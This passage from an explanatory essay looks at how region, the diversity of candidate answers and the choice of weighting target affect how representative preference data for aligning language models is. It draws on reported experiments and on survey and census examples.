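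All these methods depend on the definition of a neighbour, which *Estimating the prevalence of anemia rates among children under five* (2022) describes as a source of subjectivity. One way to choose between definitions such as shared borders and shared languages is to hide a well-sampled region's data, predict its preferences under each definition, and compare the predictions with the region's real choices.

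### Missing regions and missing answers

A region without annotators breaks a condition that raking and MRP both need, which Giordano and colleagues call overlap.

A spatial model can still estimate such a region, but λ is zero, so the estimate is entirely a prediction. If D, E and F had no annotators, a model that borrowed only from neighbours would put all three near C's 0.62, which is just as wrong as letting C's annotators represent them. The model's advantage is that its uncertainty should grow with each step away from C.

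Even a perfect sample reveals little if annotators choose between nearly identical answers. Every region would then split close to 50–50, so the covariance between recruitment and preference would be close to zero and the map would show only noise. Both checks would suggest no regional skew, even if residents disagreed strongly about answers they never saw.

Language models rarely express traditional or survival values by default. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. On average, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

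They also tested how the choice of answers affects training. Using PRISM's prompts, they built three datasets, with answers sampled independently from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, or varied answers that one Llama model wrote together. GPT-4o took the place of the annotators and always chose the answer that best fitted a particular value. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the result expressed the value more strongly than the original model did. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, where 50% means no change:

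| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent answers | 21 models | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The judge in effect simulated a pool of people who all consistently favoured the same value. Even when everyone in the pool favoured traditional values, their choices taught the model almost nothing about those values if the answers came independently from one model. Giving more weight to people with traditional values couldn't have fixed this, because the pool contained no one else. Varied answers from one model also worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models.

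One limit of the experiment is that GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the trained models. It matched the researchers' own labels only 86% of the time on one scale and 78% on the other. The gains also depended on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning alone, varied answers raised the figure for secular-rational values only to 55–57%, perhaps because the models already leaned toward those values.

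The answers that annotators compare may differ by region. Zhang and colleagues found that some models' answers reflected more traditional and survival values in Hindi than in English. If annotators judge answers generated in their own language, people in Delhi and Chicago could appear to have different tastes because they were shown different answers.

Recorded choices may not reflect real preferences either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. If such readings vary by region, a map will show clusters and weights will produce an average, but the average will combine answers to different questions. Consistency checks don't solve this, because someone can apply an unusual definition consistently.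 Filtering for consistency can still change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's view of whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't prove that the filtered labels are right.

### Whose preferences should the average represent?

Weights need a target population, and the choice can change which answer wins. Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's users live in A, 25% in B, 20% in C, 12% in D, 8% in E and 5% in F. Suppose also that a government agency uses the chatbot to reply to benefit claims, and that its claimants are divided equally between E and F:

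| Target population | Share preferring the direct answer |
|---|---|
| All residents | 0.55 |
| Chatbot users | 0.62 |
| Benefit claimants | 0.41 |

The unweighted pool, at 0.644, is less than 3 points from the users' average but 23 points from the claimants'. How representative the annotators are therefore depends on what their data is used for.

The case for weighting by population is that it counts everyone equally, including people who may use the chatbot later. Weighting by current users can make an existing skew permanent. If the chatbot's style puts off people in F, few of them will use it, and weighting by users will then give their preferences little weight.

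The case for weighting by users is that they experience the answers directly and know what they need from them. Zhang and colleagues chose this target for Community Alignment. They tried to match each country's users of generative AI on age, gender and education. For ethnicity, they used census figures or the best alternative. They missed the target by a wide margin, partly for practical reasons. Annotators over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call, and everyone needed some English to follow the instructions. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Because the target was clear, outsiders can see how far the sample falls short.

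Weighting by the people affected makes most sense when they and the users are different groups, as at the benefits agency. But it is often hard to say who is affected by a general-purpose chatbot, and by how much. Both may also vary by use, so a single reward model could need several sets of weights.

How countries are weighted matters even when all of them have good data. In the YouGov survey, Llama's default answer won 49% of choices if all five countries count equally, but about 41% if they count by population. The share falls because India, where the answer was least popular, has roughly two-thirds of the five countries' people.

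Another objection is that an average may suit no region. If people in three regions want very direct answers and people in the other three want very cautious ones, a reward model that favours answers in between could disappoint people in all six. In the six-region example, a chatbot that always gave the direct answer would go against the majority in D, E and F.

Small-area estimates would let the chatbot treat regions differently. If it gave direct answers in A, B and C and hedged ones in D, E and F, it would satisfy about 62% of residents instead of 55%. The improvement is small because every region contains a large minority, as every country did in the YouGov survey. To satisfy more of the remaining 38%, the chatbot would have to adapt to individuals, for example by letting them choose how direct its answers are.
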